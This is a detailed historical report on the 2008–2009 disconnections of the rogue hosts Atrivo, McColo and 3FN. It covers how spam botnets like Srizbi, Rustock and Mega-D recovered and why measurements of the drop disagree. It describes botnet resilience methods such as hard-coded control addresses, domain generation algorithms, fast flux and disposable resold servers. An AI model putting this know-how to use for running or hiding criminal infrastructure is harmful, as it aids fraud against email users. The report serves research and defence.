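# Takedowns of rogue hosting providers and how quickly illicit activity moved elsewhere

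## How botnets depend on hosting companies, and how a takedown is measured

Hosting companies rent out servers and the internet connections that make them reachable. Most remove customers who turn out to be running a fraud, but some knowingly take the fraudsters' money, ignore complaints and resist police requests, a business known as bulletproof hosting. Their customers use the rented servers to store phishing pages, stolen data and malware, and to direct botnets, which are large groups of infected computers ("bots") that take orders from one operator. Since 2008, carriers, courts, police forces and sanctions authorities have closed or acted against a series of these hosts, of which the American company McColo is the best-known example. Each time a host is disconnected, the question is how much of the criminal activity stops and for how long.

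### The path of one spam message

Spam is the easiest of these activities to follow from end to end, because researchers have read the internal records of Cutwail, a large spam botnet. By one estimate, Cutwail sent 46.5% of all spam at its peak in May 2009. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues analysed 16 servers that Cutwail's operators had rented. The researchers obtained the servers from the hosting companies in August 2010.

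Spammers often rent the botnet that sends their messages. On a private spammers' forum, sending a million messages cost $100 to $500, and renting a botnet that could send 100 million a day cost $10,000 a month. Customers of the Cutwail botnet received a login to a web page on a control server, the machine from which bots fetch their instructions. There they wrote the message as a template with blanks, tested it with SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, and revised it until it passed. They also supplied a list of recipients and a start time.

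On each infected home computer, a small loader program had already fetched the spam engine and a list of numerical addresses of control servers. The computer contacted one of those servers and received the template, part of the recipient list, a dictionary of 71,377 entries for inventing names, and settings such as the sending rate. It then worked on its own, filling in the template's blanks differently for each message and offering the message to the recipient's mail server. Mail servers accepted 30.3% of the about 1.7 trillion attempts in the records. Invalid addresses caused 53.3% of the failures, and blocklists, which are shared lists of known spam senders that mail servers check before accepting anything, caused another 16.9%.

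A spam message also depends on hosting after it is delivered, because the website it links to needs a server. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced a Viagra advertisement that the Grum botnet delivered in October 2010. The shop's domain name came from a Russian registrar. The server that translated the name into an address was in China, the shop's website was in Brazil, and the payment page was in Turkey.

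A control server does little of the work itself. It sends short instructions and collects results, while the bots send the spam using their victims' bandwidth. Some bots could send more than 1,500 messages a minute. This is why the 13 Cutwail control servers the researchers had access to could control bots at about 121,000 internet addresses on an average day. The number of botnets was also small. In *Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, John, Moshchuk and colleagues compared 50 days of spam arriving at the University of Washington in spring 2008 with the output of bots they ran in a controlled environment. They attributed 79% of the spam to six botnets, including 35% to Srizbi.

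Several of these botnets could not easily recover from losing a server. In three of them, the control server's numerical address was written into the malware, and copies of one, Rustock, used the same address for 164 days without interruption. If the machine at that address goes offline, the home computers stay infected but have nothing to send until the operator finds a way to reach them again. John and colleagues also found control servers for four different botnets within one block of neighbouring addresses, so the loss of one host could stop several botnets from sending at once.

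### What a host needs to stay online

A bulletproof host needs the same resources as a legitimate one, and someone can cut off each of them.

| What the host needs | What it does | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Houses and runs the machines | Landlord or data-centre operator; police with a warrant |
| Servers | Hold the customers' programs and data | Their owner, if the host only rents them; police, by seizure |
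| Internet addresses | Numbers by which other computers reach the servers | The regional registry that allocated them, or the company that leased them out |
| Autonomous system | A network with its own number that announces to other networks which addresses it can reach | The regional registry that assigned the number |
| Upstream providers | Carriers through which the host reaches the rest of the internet | The carriers themselves |
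| Domain names | Readable names that lead to the addresses | The registrar that sold the name, or the registry that runs the ending, such as .com |
| Payments | Bring in the customers' money | Payment companies and banks, sometimes under sanctions |

Some of the things a hosting company depends on are harder to replace than others. If a carrier stops passing on a host's route announcements, every server in the building becomes unreachable at once, though the machines keep running and their data survive. A host's autonomous system number is a much less useful target. According to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, a host can get a new number within two to five business days and move the same addresses to it.

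The table also assumes that the host owns its network, but many hosts do not. Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* describes some hosts with their own data centres and a large number that resell other companies' servers. The best-documented reseller is MaxiDed, which Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues examined in *Platforms in Everything*. Dutch police seized its database in 2018. MaxiDed had no autonomous system or IP addresses of its own. Outside merchants offered server packages through its web shop, each labelled with the kinds of abuse it allowed. The servers belonged to 394 upstream hosting companies, most of which had no visible connection with MaxiDed. Customers paid in advance and bore the loss if the real owner noticed and switched the server off, so they rented for short periods and treated the servers as disposable.

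A carrier can do little against such a business. Blocking the networks that hold its servers would also block the honest customers on them, which is why CISA advises against filtering whole autonomous systems without weighing the damage. Disrupting payments looked more promising for a time. MaxiDed accepted 23 forms of payment over the years, and disruptions to them hurt it until it moved to cryptocurrency. It made well under $280,000 in profit on revenue of $3.4 million in seven years, and Noroozian and colleagues reasoned that even a modest rise in costs might have made it unsustainable. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) reports that disposable rented servers are now the usual arrangement. Intel 471 expects lasting results only where authorities also reach the upstream companies, domain registration, payments and trusted middlemen.

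None of this makes the hosts literally bulletproof. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Bulletproof hosting providers* calls the word "pure marketing" and considers these services as open to disruption as any others. Customers are buying the host's refusal to cooperate, which does not bind the carriers, registrars and landlords in the right-hand column.

### How bots find a server that has moved

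An operator who loses a control server has to tell the bots where the new one is. One solution is a domain generation algorithm, code in the malware that computes a changing list of domain names where bots look for a control server. In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) worked out the algorithm used by Torpig, a botnet that stole bank logins. Each bot derived a name from the current week and year and tried it with the endings .com, .net and .biz. If none of the three domains gave a valid answer, the bot derived another name from the day's date. For 25 January 2009, the published routine gives "yhhsx6anj". The operator needs to own only one name on the list and can register the next if a registrar suspends it.

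Anyone else who knows the algorithm can register the next name. Torpig's operators had not bought their names far ahead, so the researchers bought three weeks' worth, and from 25 January the bots reported to the researchers' sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives traffic intended for a botnet's control server. It worked for ten days, until the operators distributed an update with a new algorithm. Defenders can't always afford to do this. Newer versions of the Conficker worm generated 50,000 names a day, and buying them all at market prices would have cost between $91.3 million and $182.5 million a year. The Torpig researchers concluded that defenders needed the registrars' help, but observed that registrars often lacked the resources or the incentive to give it.

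Fast flux hides a server behind a rapidly changing set of intermediary machines and addresses. A visitor who looks up the domain name receives the address of a compromised computer, which relays the traffic to the real server. NSA's *Fast Flux* (2025), a joint advisory led by the US National Security Agency, reports that the addresses typically change every three to five minutes, so a blocked address is usually already out of use. Some bulletproof hosts sell fast flux as an extra. One told customers that they only had to add a "dummy server interface" in the control panel for complaints and blocklist entries to fall on the dummies instead of the real server. The technique still depends on the domain name, and if the registrar suspends it, all the changing addresses become useless at once.

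### Three measurements

The effect of a takedown has three main measures. The first is the depth of the fall, which compares activity just before and just after the event. If a mail server received 1,000 spam messages a day before the takedown and 400 after, the fall is 60%. The second is recovery time, which runs from the takedown until the measured activity returns to its earlier level. The third is displacement, the movement of activity to another provider after its first one closes. Displacement can leave the total almost unchanged even when the original host never reopens.

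The measured fall in activity after a takedown depends on the period chosen as "before". *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied police action against websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic to knock it offline. Police tend to time such actions for Christmas, when attacks normally rise, so simply comparing December with November would understate the effect. The study's attack records began almost a year and a half before the first seizures. A measure of recovery must specify what recovered as well as when. A seized website may be back under a new name within days while its customers stay away, so the study tracked the sites, their visitors and the volume of attacks separately.

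To trace activity to a new host, an investigator needs an identifier that stays the same after the move, such as a domain name. Intel 471 listed the domain names used by customers of one disrupted host and looked up, two months later, which addresses they pointed to. Such lookups often lead only to a reverse proxy, a server that answers visitors on behalf of another server and hides that server's address. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) ranked Cloudflare, a large operator of such proxies, among the ten most abused providers for each of spam, phishing, malware and control servers. That ranking does not establish where the criminal servers physically were.

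### Why the counts disagree

Published figures for the same takedown can differ widely without anyone having made a mistake. Grooten (2012) remarked in *VBSpam comparative review May 2012* that there are few statistics on which all anti-spam companies agree. Musat and Petre (2010), writing from inside the industry in *On the relevance of spam feeds*, attributed part of the problem to most vendors' tendency to treat their own supply of spam as a fair sample of the whole.

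A spam trap is a mailbox that should receive no mail. DomainTools' *Security Information Exchange (SIE) Spam Email Channels* uses addresses that nobody has ever used or that their owners have given up. Everything that arrives is therefore spam, but it comes only from botnets that have the address on their lists. Those lists have little in common, and the largest overlap John and colleagues found between two botnets was 28%. If a takedown stops a botnet that sent more spam to one company's traps than to a competitor's, the first company will report a much larger drop. Levchenko and colleagues used four trap feeds covering the same three months of 2010, and the number of web links in them ranged from 12.5 million to 451.6 million. The feed with the most links did not have the most distinct domain names.

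A working mail server behind a blocklist counts only the spam that the list lets through. John and colleagues estimated that a good list stops almost 60% of spam, and in the Cutwail records, 75.3% of bots were on at least one list within six hours of coming online. The server therefore receives mostly spam from newly infected machines. Suppose 1,000 spam messages a day are sent to it, 600 of them from listed machines, and a takedown silences machines that sent 500 of those 600. An unfiltered spam trap receiving the same mix would record a fall of 50%, while the server would still receive 400 messages a day. If the takedown instead silenced machines that sent 300 of the 400 messages from unlisted machines, the trap would record a fall of 30% and the server a fall of 75%.

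A sinkhole counts the infected computers that connect to it rather than spam, and those computers keep connecting after the spam has stopped, until someone cleans them. In ten days the Torpig sinkhole recorded 1,247,642 internet addresses, but the identifiers sent by the bots showed only about 182,800 machines. Counting addresses therefore overstated the number of infected machines almost sevenfold, because providers regularly give home connections new addresses. The error is smaller over shorter intervals. Torpig's address and machine counts differed by 1.3% on average when taken hourly and by 36.5% when taken daily. The median number of machines online at any one time was about 49,000. Both this figure and the ten-day total of machines are fair measures of the botnet's size, and Microsoft's *Top bots in 2012 so far* (2012) lists another, the number of messages a botnet sends.

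Comparing each measure with its own past values removes some of these problems, because a measure that is always too low can still show a change. Vu and colleagues checked this for commercial estimates of website traffic by comparing them with their own logs of visits to the seized sites. The estimates were lower, but the two series rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.81. For the attacks themselves, they used four sets of records: two from academic researchers, one from a security company, and one from the counters that the attack-selling websites publish about themselves. A drop that appears in all four is hard to attribute to a gap in any one of them.

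## McColo, 2008: two carriers cut off a host and spam falls by more than half

McColo kept its servers in an office tower in San Jose, California. On the afternoon of 11 November 2008 its two upstream providers stopped carrying its traffic, and within hours the world's spam fell by more than half. No court or police force had ordered the providers to act. Seven weeks earlier another Californian host had lost its upstream providers in much the same way, and part of its criminal business had moved to McColo.

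### Atrivo's customers move to McColo

The earlier host was Atrivo, also called Intercage. A white paper mentioned in iTnews' *Intercage demise causes spam levels to fall* (2008) described 78% of the domains and mail servers on Atrivo's network as hostile. Atrivo's carrier, Pacific Internet Exchange, disconnected it on 20 September. A second carrier, UnitedLayer, took it on a few days later but dropped it on 25 September because the problems continued.

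The effect on spam was small. MessageLabs, an email-security company that later belonged to Symantec, reported that spam made up 70.1% of all email in September, down 8.1% from August. It did not expect the decline to last, reasoning that operators could direct their bots to a new control server within days (*Atrivo/Intercage’s disconnection briefly disrupts spam levels*, 2008).

Many of these botnets moved their control servers to McColo. *Another one bytes the dust*, by the blocklist operator Spamhaus, cites investigators who found that many of McColo's control servers had started out at Atrivo. Disconnecting Atrivo had therefore mostly displaced these botnets and left more of them dependent on a single building.

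### The carriers withdraw

McColo had American postal addresses and internet addresses from the North American registry, but according to Spamhaus its operators were in Moscow. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) lists child sexual abuse images, fake pharmacies and botnet controllers among the things its customers hosted. Some customers also ran programs that collected email addresses from websites. Project Honey Pot plants trap addresses on more than 20,000 sites and records who collects them. It attributed over 30 million spam messages sent to its traps since June 2006 to collectors at McColo.

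McColo's largest customer appears to have been Reactor Mailer, a spam service that a firm called Elphisoft rented out. Stern (2009), in *The Rise and Fall of Reactor Mailer*, reconstructed the service from measurements at IronPort, an email-security company owned by Cisco. Its bots ran the Srizbi malware and at their peak sent about 60% of the world's spam, as many as 80 billion messages a day. Elphisoft leased at least 25 servers, each with its own pool of bots, all in McColo's building and on one block of neighbouring IP addresses. Stern calls this a critical error in planning. Rustock and Mega-D, two other large spam botnets, also had control servers there. Stewart (2009), the head of malware research at the security company SecureWorks, recalls that SecureWorks had listed the botnets that depended on McColo and predicted that closing it would halve the world's spam.

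Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing, and Spamhaus had been warning about it for several years. In November, the Washington Post compiled findings from SecureWorks and other researchers and showed them to the two carriers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, which then both withdrew their service. IronPort saw the connection go down at 1:30 p.m. California time, according to Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008).

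Some researchers thought the carriers should have acted much sooner. *How Can So Much Spam Come From One Place?* (Krebs, 2008) quotes John Bambenek of the SANS Internet Storm Center, who doubted that either carrier had been unaware of what McColo was hosting. Benny Ng of Hurricane Electric replied that there had been "no compelling overall picture" before the newspaper's report. The company checked spam blocklists for its customers' addresses, but McColo's control servers did not appear on them because control servers send no spam themselves. Ng said that inspecting customers' traffic to learn more would have been illegal. The point about blocklists is correct, but it does not explain why years of warnings from Spamhaus had no effect.

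A federal law enforcement official told Krebs that the authorities had been investigating McColo but had struggled to build a case that would convince a jury of its complicity. The carriers did not need such proof, so they could act within days of seeing the evidence. Spamhaus, however, assumed that the shutdown had sidelined any criminal investigations into McColo's customers.

The carriers had cut only McColo's connection, and its servers were still in the tower with their old IP addresses. On Saturday 15 November, McColo found a bandwidth reseller, Giglinx, that linked it to the San Jose node of the European carrier Telia. Bots that had been trying the old addresses for four days could now connect, and Spamhaus saw them sending spam again. Telia cancelled the route within a few hours according to Spamhaus, or on Sunday according to Krebs. A bot had to reach its old server only once to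 receive the address of a new one, and the security company FireEye estimated that the route may have been up long enough for Rustock's operators to reclaim 10,000 to 15,000 of about 100,000 infected machines.

### How far spam fell

Published figures for the drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus counted raw delivery attempts, before any filtering, and saw a decline of about 60%. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year based on the business email that Google filtered, gives 70%. Krebs (2008), in *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off*, reports that IronPort saw a drop of roughly 66% by the first evening, and Stern reports a drop of two thirds in the volume reaching SpamCop, a system of spam traps. The measurements taken before filtering agree fairly well, at 60% to 70%.

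Spamhaus attributed the low figures to organisations that counted spam only after their blocklists had removed most of what botnets sent. Adam O'Donnell of Cloudmark, which makes spam filters, similarly told Krebs that people with good filters probably noticed little change, while people with poor ones noticed a lot.

Network operators on a mailing list in December reported very different changes in spam. Kelly (2008), in *McColo and SPAM*, reported that spam at the Irish hosting company Blacknight had dropped dramatically, then gradually risen, though not yet to its earlier level. In the same discussion, Frank Bulk, whose network received more than two million messages a day, reported no decrease. He did not say whether this count was taken before or after filtering.

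Clayton could examine each stage of filtering separately. The data came from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers and covered 6 October to 24 November 2008. Legitimate mail stayed at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so the fall in spam was not part of a general fall in email. Before the disconnection, spam volume varied widely from day to day, which Clayton takes as a sign of a few very large senders. Afterwards it was much lower and steadier.

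The provider first ran checks that needed little computing power. For some customers it refused mail from addresses on a blocklist, and for some it refused mail to mailboxes that did not exist. A content filter then examined the messages that passed. The disconnection made the initial checks less useful. On some days before it, the provider had turned away 900,000 messages to non-existent mailboxes, and afterwards it turned away about 50,000 a day. Blocklist rejections fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole.

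The likely reason is that many of the machines in McColo's big, active botnets were already on the blocklists, so a larger share of the remaining spam came from unlisted senders. Clayton concludes that an organisation relying on a blocklist alone would have seen a smaller percentage reduction than one with a content filter. The blocklist figures cover only the first half of November and a few of the provider's customers, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

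### One company's spam, with and without Srizbi

*Understanding the World’s Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) separated Srizbi's spam from that of other botnets, which most measurements of the fall could not do. Srizbi had its own network driver, and the first packet of every connection it opened carried a combination of technical settings that no ordinary operating system used. The researchers matched these packets with mail logs to identify the messages Srizbi had sent.

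They first used this to estimate the size of the botnet before the shutdown, by comparing the infected machines that contacted a company in Tokyo with those that contacted the University of Wisconsin. Suppose 120,000 infected machines contacted the company in a day, 180,000 contacted the university, and 90,000 contacted both. Half of the machines that contacted the university then also contacted the company. If the botnet chose its recipients independently, half of all its machines contacted the company, so it had 240,000 in total. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap. For April 2008, it was between 210,000 and 275,000 active machines a day. If both sites tended to appear on the same address lists, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low.

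The Tokyo company's mail logs show how much of its spam disappeared with Srizbi. The figures are in millions of messages a month, and the last column is the total without Srizbi.

| Month | All spam | From Srizbi | Srizbi's share | From other senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2008 | 20.1 | 7.5 | 37% | 12.6 |
| May 2008 | 25.1 | 10.7 | 43% | 14.4 |
| June 2008 | 25.1 | 11.3 | 45% | 13.7 |
| July 2008 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 30% | 12.1 |
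| January 2009 | 10.9 | 0.6 | 6% | 10.3 |
| February 2009 | 11.6 | 1.0 | 8% | 10.7 |
| March 2009 | 13.5 | 0.2 | 2% | 13.3 |

Srizbi's share fell from 30–45% to 2–8%. The company's total stayed at about half its peak for more than four months, and its network operator told the researchers that it was still low in early May 2009. At another site, on a scientific research network, spam had almost returned to its old level by April. The University of Wisconsin had received only 11–15% of its spam from Srizbi in early 2008, so its spam had much less room to fall when the botnet disappeared. Mori and colleagues suspect that the differences come from how spammers collect addresses. They have no mail records from the Tokyo company between July and late December, so the table shows the levels before and after the fall but not the fall itself.

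### Srizbi's second way home

Srizbi's operators had prepared for the loss of their servers. John and colleagues had noticed that when a Srizbi bot could not reach its main control server, it tried to find another using built-in addresses or domain names it computed. After 11 November hundreds of thousands of bots began doing this at once.

The computed names came from a domain generation algorithm and looked random, for example "qpqduqud.com". Accounts of the timetable differ. Softpedia's *Major Botnet Resurrection Partially Prevented* describes four new names every day, while Fengmin Gong of FireEye describes a three-day cycle in *A botnet with a contingency plan* (2008).

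FireEye's researchers worked out the algorithm from the malware and registered a couple of hundred of the domain names before the operators could. For two weeks, the bots that contacted these domains received no commands. But the algorithm kept generating new names, and FireEye decided it could no longer afford to buy them.

The operators moved in as soon as FireEye stopped. Keizer (2008), in *Massive botnet returns from the dead, starts spamming*, dates the first successful connections to late on Tuesday 25 November. The new control servers were mostly in Estonia, and the domain names came from Russia. According to Computerwoche's *Estonian ISP cuts off control servers for Srizbi botnet*, the host was Starline Web Services, a very small provider in Tallinn that hosted four of the control domains.

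For about 13 hours, some 100,000 infected machines could connect, according to The Register's *Srizbi spam botnet in failed resurrection*. FireEye did not know how many did, because many of the computers were probably switched off. The machines that connected immediately resumed sending spam. Their operators gave them new templates aimed at Russian speakers, most likely to test whether the bots still worked. Then the Estonian servers went offline. Hillar Aarelaid, head of security at Estonia's national computer emergency team, confirmed that the sites had closed. One server in Frankfurt was still running when The Register published its report.

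Alex Lanstein of FireEye believed that the operators would have sent English-language templates next if Estonia had not reacted so quickly. FireEye took part in these events and had reason to think well of the outcome, but independent traffic records support part of its account. Mori and colleagues examined 15 minutes of traffic a day on a link between Japan and the United States, and could distinguish two versions of Srizbi by their packets. The older and far more common version vanished on the day of the shutdown and never returned. The newer one, which had first appeared in late October, disappeared at the same time and came back about two weeks later, but it never spread as widely as the old version had.

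### The return of each botnet

Rustock was the first to send spam again. The server addresses written into its malware made recovery difficult, but the weekend connection through Telia had given its operators another chance to reach some of the infected computers. The Register reports that the botnet restarted in the week before Srizbi's brief return. By early December it had gone quiet again, according to Marshal8e6, a security company that identifies botnets from the spam in its traps. By mid-January Stewart estimated that Rustock had 130,000 bots, slightly fewer than a year earlier but enough to make it one of the largest botnets.

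Mega-D's operators needed about three weeks to set up new control servers. Hines (2008), in *Mega-D Botnet on the Comeback*, reports that by 9 December the botnet had accounted for up to 48% of the spam in Marshal8e6's traps. Total spam was then about 40% of its September level, so Mega-D was sending the equivalent of roughly a fifth of September's spam. The operators had altered the malware considerably and were using templates that researchers had previously seen in Rustock. Marshal8e6 could not tell whether they had copied a competitor or also ran Rustock. Symantec's *January 2009 MessageLabs Intelligence Report* (2009) ranks Mega-D first for output, at more than 26 million messages a minute.

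The evidence on Srizbi conflicts. Stern writes that the botnet was again sending 60% of all spam by early February 2009, and that only then did Microsoft end it, by adding Srizbi to the free removal tool distributed with Windows updates. After that, in IronPort's data, spam fell back to its June 2007 level. On this account, the McColo shutdown interrupted the botnet for two or three months, and the cleaning of infected computers ended it.

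Other observers saw no such comeback. Stewart wrote on 13 January that Srizbi had still not recovered and might be gone for good. ITWeb reports that Marshal8e6 also considered it effectively inoperative since November. At the Tokyo company, Srizbi accounted for 6% of spam in January and 8% in February. Stern's figures for total spam are just as hard to reconcile with other data, because Google saw spam return to its old level in the same weeks that IronPort saw it collapse.

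In the Tokyo records, the number of Srizbi messages fell by about three quarters between February and March, as one would expect if Microsoft's tool was removing the malware. The tool therefore probably helped end Srizbi, but by then the botnet was already much smaller than Stern describes. Most of the evidence suggests that it lost more than half its capacity in November and did not regain it.

### When total spam recovered

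Martin (2008), in *Spam levels bounce back*, collected the first estimates of the rise at the end of November, when IronPort's and MessageLabs' figures already differed widely. MessageLabs dated spam's full recovery to February, according to eWeek (2009), while Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dated it to the second half of March. Symantec, MessageLabs' parent company, reported separately in *State of Spam* (2009) that spam was still below its old level in April.

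| Date | Measured by | Spam compared with its level before the shutdown | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of November 2008 | IronPort | Less than half | Martin |
| End of November 2008 | MessageLabs | About two thirds | Martin |
| 9 December 2008 | Marshal8e6 | About 40% of September's level | Hines |
| 26 January 2009 | Google | About 77% | Calculated from Google |
| 27 January 2009 | MessageLabs | 80–90% | Symantec |
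| February 2009 | MessageLabs | Fully recovered | eWeek |
| Second half of March 2009 | Google | Fully recovered, as a seven-day average | Google |
| April 2009 | Symantec | 91% | Symantec |

The 77% combines two of Google's numbers. A 70% fall leaves 30 of every 100 messages, and the later 156% rise brings that to about 77 if it is measured from the low point.

Sources disagree about whether spam recovered in February or March partly because they define recovery differently. BetaNews' *Latest Postini spam stats show the post-McColo calm is over* reports that in Google's data, too, spam reached its old level on single days in February, but did not stay there for seven days in a row until late March. Counting from 11 November, recovery took about three months by the single-day measure and a little over four months by the seven-day measure. The seven-day measure is better because spam varies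 so much from day to day that a single peak is weak evidence of the spammers' capacity.

MessageLabs reported spam as a share of email, which makes comparison harder still. If 75 of every 100 messages are spam and the spam then halves, 37.5 spam messages remain alongside 25 legitimate ones, so spam's share falls only 15 points, to 60%, even though its volume has fallen by 50%. Readers who mistake these shares for volumes will underestimate both the fall and the subsequent rise.

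The pre-shutdown level is also an imperfect baseline. Spam had peaked for the year on 23 April, when Google blocked 194 messages per user, so by November it was already below that peak. But it had grown by about 1% a day in the first quarter of 2008, a record at the time. If growth would have resumed in early 2009 without the shutdown, the shutdown was still reducing spam in March, even though volume had returned to its pre-shutdown level. Google's figures don't show whether growth would have resumed, because it had almost stopped in the months before the shutdown.

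### Relocated botnets and growing competitors

Mega-D and Rustock came back because their operators found other hosts, but this cannot explain the whole recovery if Srizbi, the largest of the three, stayed small. Estimates of Srizbi's share of the world's spam before the shutdown range from 40% in The Register to 60% in Stern's measurements. That share would still have been missing in March if Mega-D and Rustock had only returned to their former output, so some botnets must have been sending considerably more than before.

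Stewart explains that this could happen so fast because spammers mostly rent their botnets, and the systems are simple enough that a customer whose botnet went down on 11 November could switch to another. Cutwail, which McColo's disconnection barely affected, increased its output soon afterwards. Xarvester, a minor botnet at the start of 2008, had become one of the leading senders by the following January with only about 60,000 bots. In a later interview with Computerwoche, Stewart estimated that spam was back to 80% to 90% of its old level and attributed the recovery to botnets that had previously been small or unknown. The rise continued even after an ordinary hosting provider shut down every control server of Bobax on 18 December, which stopped all spam from what had been the largest spam botnet in April by SecureWorks' count.

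DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown*, studied a security vendor's records of which internet addresses sent spam. The number of active spammers fell, and there was some reduction in 87% of the regions that sent spam, but the total volume recovered, so each spammer sent more on average. This is consistent with customers moving to existing botnets with spare capacity.

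At the Tokyo company, though, competitors did not fill the gap. Senders other than Srizbi had delivered between 12.1 and 14.4 million messages a month before the shutdown. They delivered 10.3 million in January, when Rustock and perhaps others were still weakened, and 13.3 million in March. The March figure was within their earlier range, so nearly all of the company's remaining reduction was spam that Srizbi would have sent. Spam from computers with ordinary Windows network settings did not increase either, with 10.7 to 13.3 million messages a month before the shutdown and 9.5 to 12.2 million after. Its share of all spam rose from 51–60% to 85–90% because Srizbi's messages had dropped out of the total. Mori and colleagues suggest instead that the share rose because spammers were switching from Srizbi to other botnets.

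Both findings can be true because botnets' address lists overlap so little. A spammer who moves from Srizbi to Cutwail reaches the people on Cutwail's lists, and a company whose addresses were mainly on Srizbi's lists may receive no more of that spammer's mail. Total spam across millions of mailboxes can return to its old level while some mailboxes still receive half as much as before.

The shutdown also gave operators a reason to redesign their botnets. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos told eWeek that some smaller botnets already used distributed control, while the big ones had kept using central servers because these still worked. At the end of March 2009, Google's Adam Swidler told BetaNews that spammers had begun moving to peer-to-peer designs, in which bots pass instructions to one another, and that another drop on this scale was unlikely. Google also suggested that operators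 might be running their botnets below full capacity to avoid drawing attention to a new host. This guess, based on the shape of the growth curve, fits poorly with evidence from DiBenedetto and colleagues that fewer senders were producing as much spam as before.

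## 3FN, 2009: a court order with a much smaller effect

With Atrivo and McColo gone, Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, considered 3FN the worst host left in the United States. In June 2009 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, persuaded a federal judge to order 3FN disconnected. The order was much harder to get around than the carriers' decision to drop McColo, but the largest measured fall in total spam was 30%. Cutwail, the botnet that depended most on 3FN, was sending spam again within days.

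### A civil case against a host

3FN was a trading name of Pricewert LLC, a company registered in Oregon that gave a Belize address as its place of business. Its only listed members were two Belizean companies at the same address. The employees the FTC found were in Ukraine and Estonia, but many of the servers were in San Jose, as McColo's had been.

The FTC brought a civil suit under a law against unfair business practices, so it did not need the kind of proof that criminal investigators had lacked against McColo. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. To get a temporary order, the FTC only had to show that it would probably win and that the public interest favoured acting. Pricewert's obvious defence was that US law generally protects hosts from liability for their customers' content. The FTC's *Memorandum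 of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2009) argued in advance that Pricewert had lost this protection by taking part in its customers' crimes.

The evidence for this came from McColo. Sean Zadig, a NASA investigator, had traced break-ins at the agency to McColo's servers and copied several under a search warrant. One of these servers had relayed instant messages between 3FN's staff and its customers. In July 2008 a customer told 3FN's head of programming that 200,000 infected computers had connected that day, and the two agreed to configure the botnet the next day. In another conversation, 3FN's senior project manager estimated that earning $500 a day from fake ad clicks would take about 20,000 clicks. FTC (2010), a presentation on the case, calls the chat logs "arguably the most important evidence".

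Other witnesses described the scale of the abuse. The Shadowserver Foundation, a security research group, had collected 4,576 different malware programs that used 3FN's servers for control between January 2008 and early May 2009. One botnet can use many such programs, so this count is a poor measure of how much spam depended on 3FN. Spamhaus had found control servers at 17 of 3FN's addresses and complained. 3FN replied that it had taken them down, but Shadowserver's records showed that at least five were still running. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had confirmed more than 500 reports of apparent child sexual abuse images on 3FN's network.

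### What the order required

The FTC filed its complaint under seal on 1 June, and Judge Ronald Whyte signed a temporary restraining order the next afternoon without hearing from Pricewert. The FTC had argued that with any warning, 3FN's customers would move to other hosts. It had also asked for a ruling before 3 June, when criminal investigators planned to search 3FN's data centre. *FTC shuts allegedly rogue Internet provider* (Robertson, 2009) reports that the FTC had never shut down an internet provider before.

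*Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2009) bound both 3FN and the companies it depended on. Data centres had to disconnect 3FN's machines, secure the area around them and cancel its staff's access credentials. Upstream providers had to cut its connection, suspend the internet addresses they had assigned to it and keep those addresses out of use. Neither group could warn 3FN, and the order's prohibitions would also apply to any company that knowingly kept serving it. The order also froze Pricewert's assets.

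A new carrier had briefly brought McColo back online, but one could not do the same for 3FN because its staff could not enter the rooms where its machines were kept. Botnet operators who had lost control servers there had to reach their bots from somewhere else.

### Lawful customers and the company's answer

The order disconnected all of 3FN's machines at three San Jose data centres, and lawful websites went offline with the criminal ones. Judge Whyte had not known about the lawful customers. After two outsiders wrote to the court, he told the FTC on 5 June to propose a remedy. By 15 June more than 20 people and companies had asked for their data, according to the court's *Order Appointing Temporary Receiver* (2009). One of them, Suren Ter-Saakov, claimed to be losing thousands of dollars a day.

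On 15 June Whyte replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction, which kept the servers offline, and appointed an outside firm as receiver to return lawful customers' files. Customers had to pay for the copying and certify that they were entitled to the data, had no other copy and knew of nothing harmful in it. If the receiver found illegal material on a server, it had to stop work on that server, so customers could lose access to their files because of what someone else had stored there.

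The receiver received 59 claims, the last on 7 July. By January 2010 all but three claimants had their data, according to the court's *Order on Motions for Default Judgment and for Appointment of Liquidating Receiver* (2010). Two of the three had not put up security for the costs, and the third, Ter-Saakov's company, had stopped communicating with the receiver. More customers may have suffered losses, since Whyte suspected that language barriers had kept some from filing claims.

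Ter-Saakov also tried to join the case and seek damages, mainly because the FTC had not told the judge that 3FN had lawful customers. Whyte denied the request in the *Order Denying Motions to Intervene* (2010). He reasoned that a complaint about the FTC's conduct was separate from the charges against Pricewert, and that the receiver gave customers enough protection.

Pricewert blamed the criminal activity on bad customers, according to Computerwoche's *Spam drops 15 percent after FTC Pricewert takedown*. A spokeswoman complained in SC Magazine's *ISP Pricewert shuttered for distributing spam* that the company had received no notice, and announced an appeal. The court's *Preliminary Injunction* (2009) records a letter from Max Christopher, who claimed to represent Pricewert. He promised cooperation and objected that the asset freeze made it hard to pay lawyers. Whyte invited the company to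 apply for money to be released for legal fees, but nobody appeared for it at the hearing, and it never answered the complaint. The FTC therefore won by default, without Pricewert ever challenging the evidence in court.

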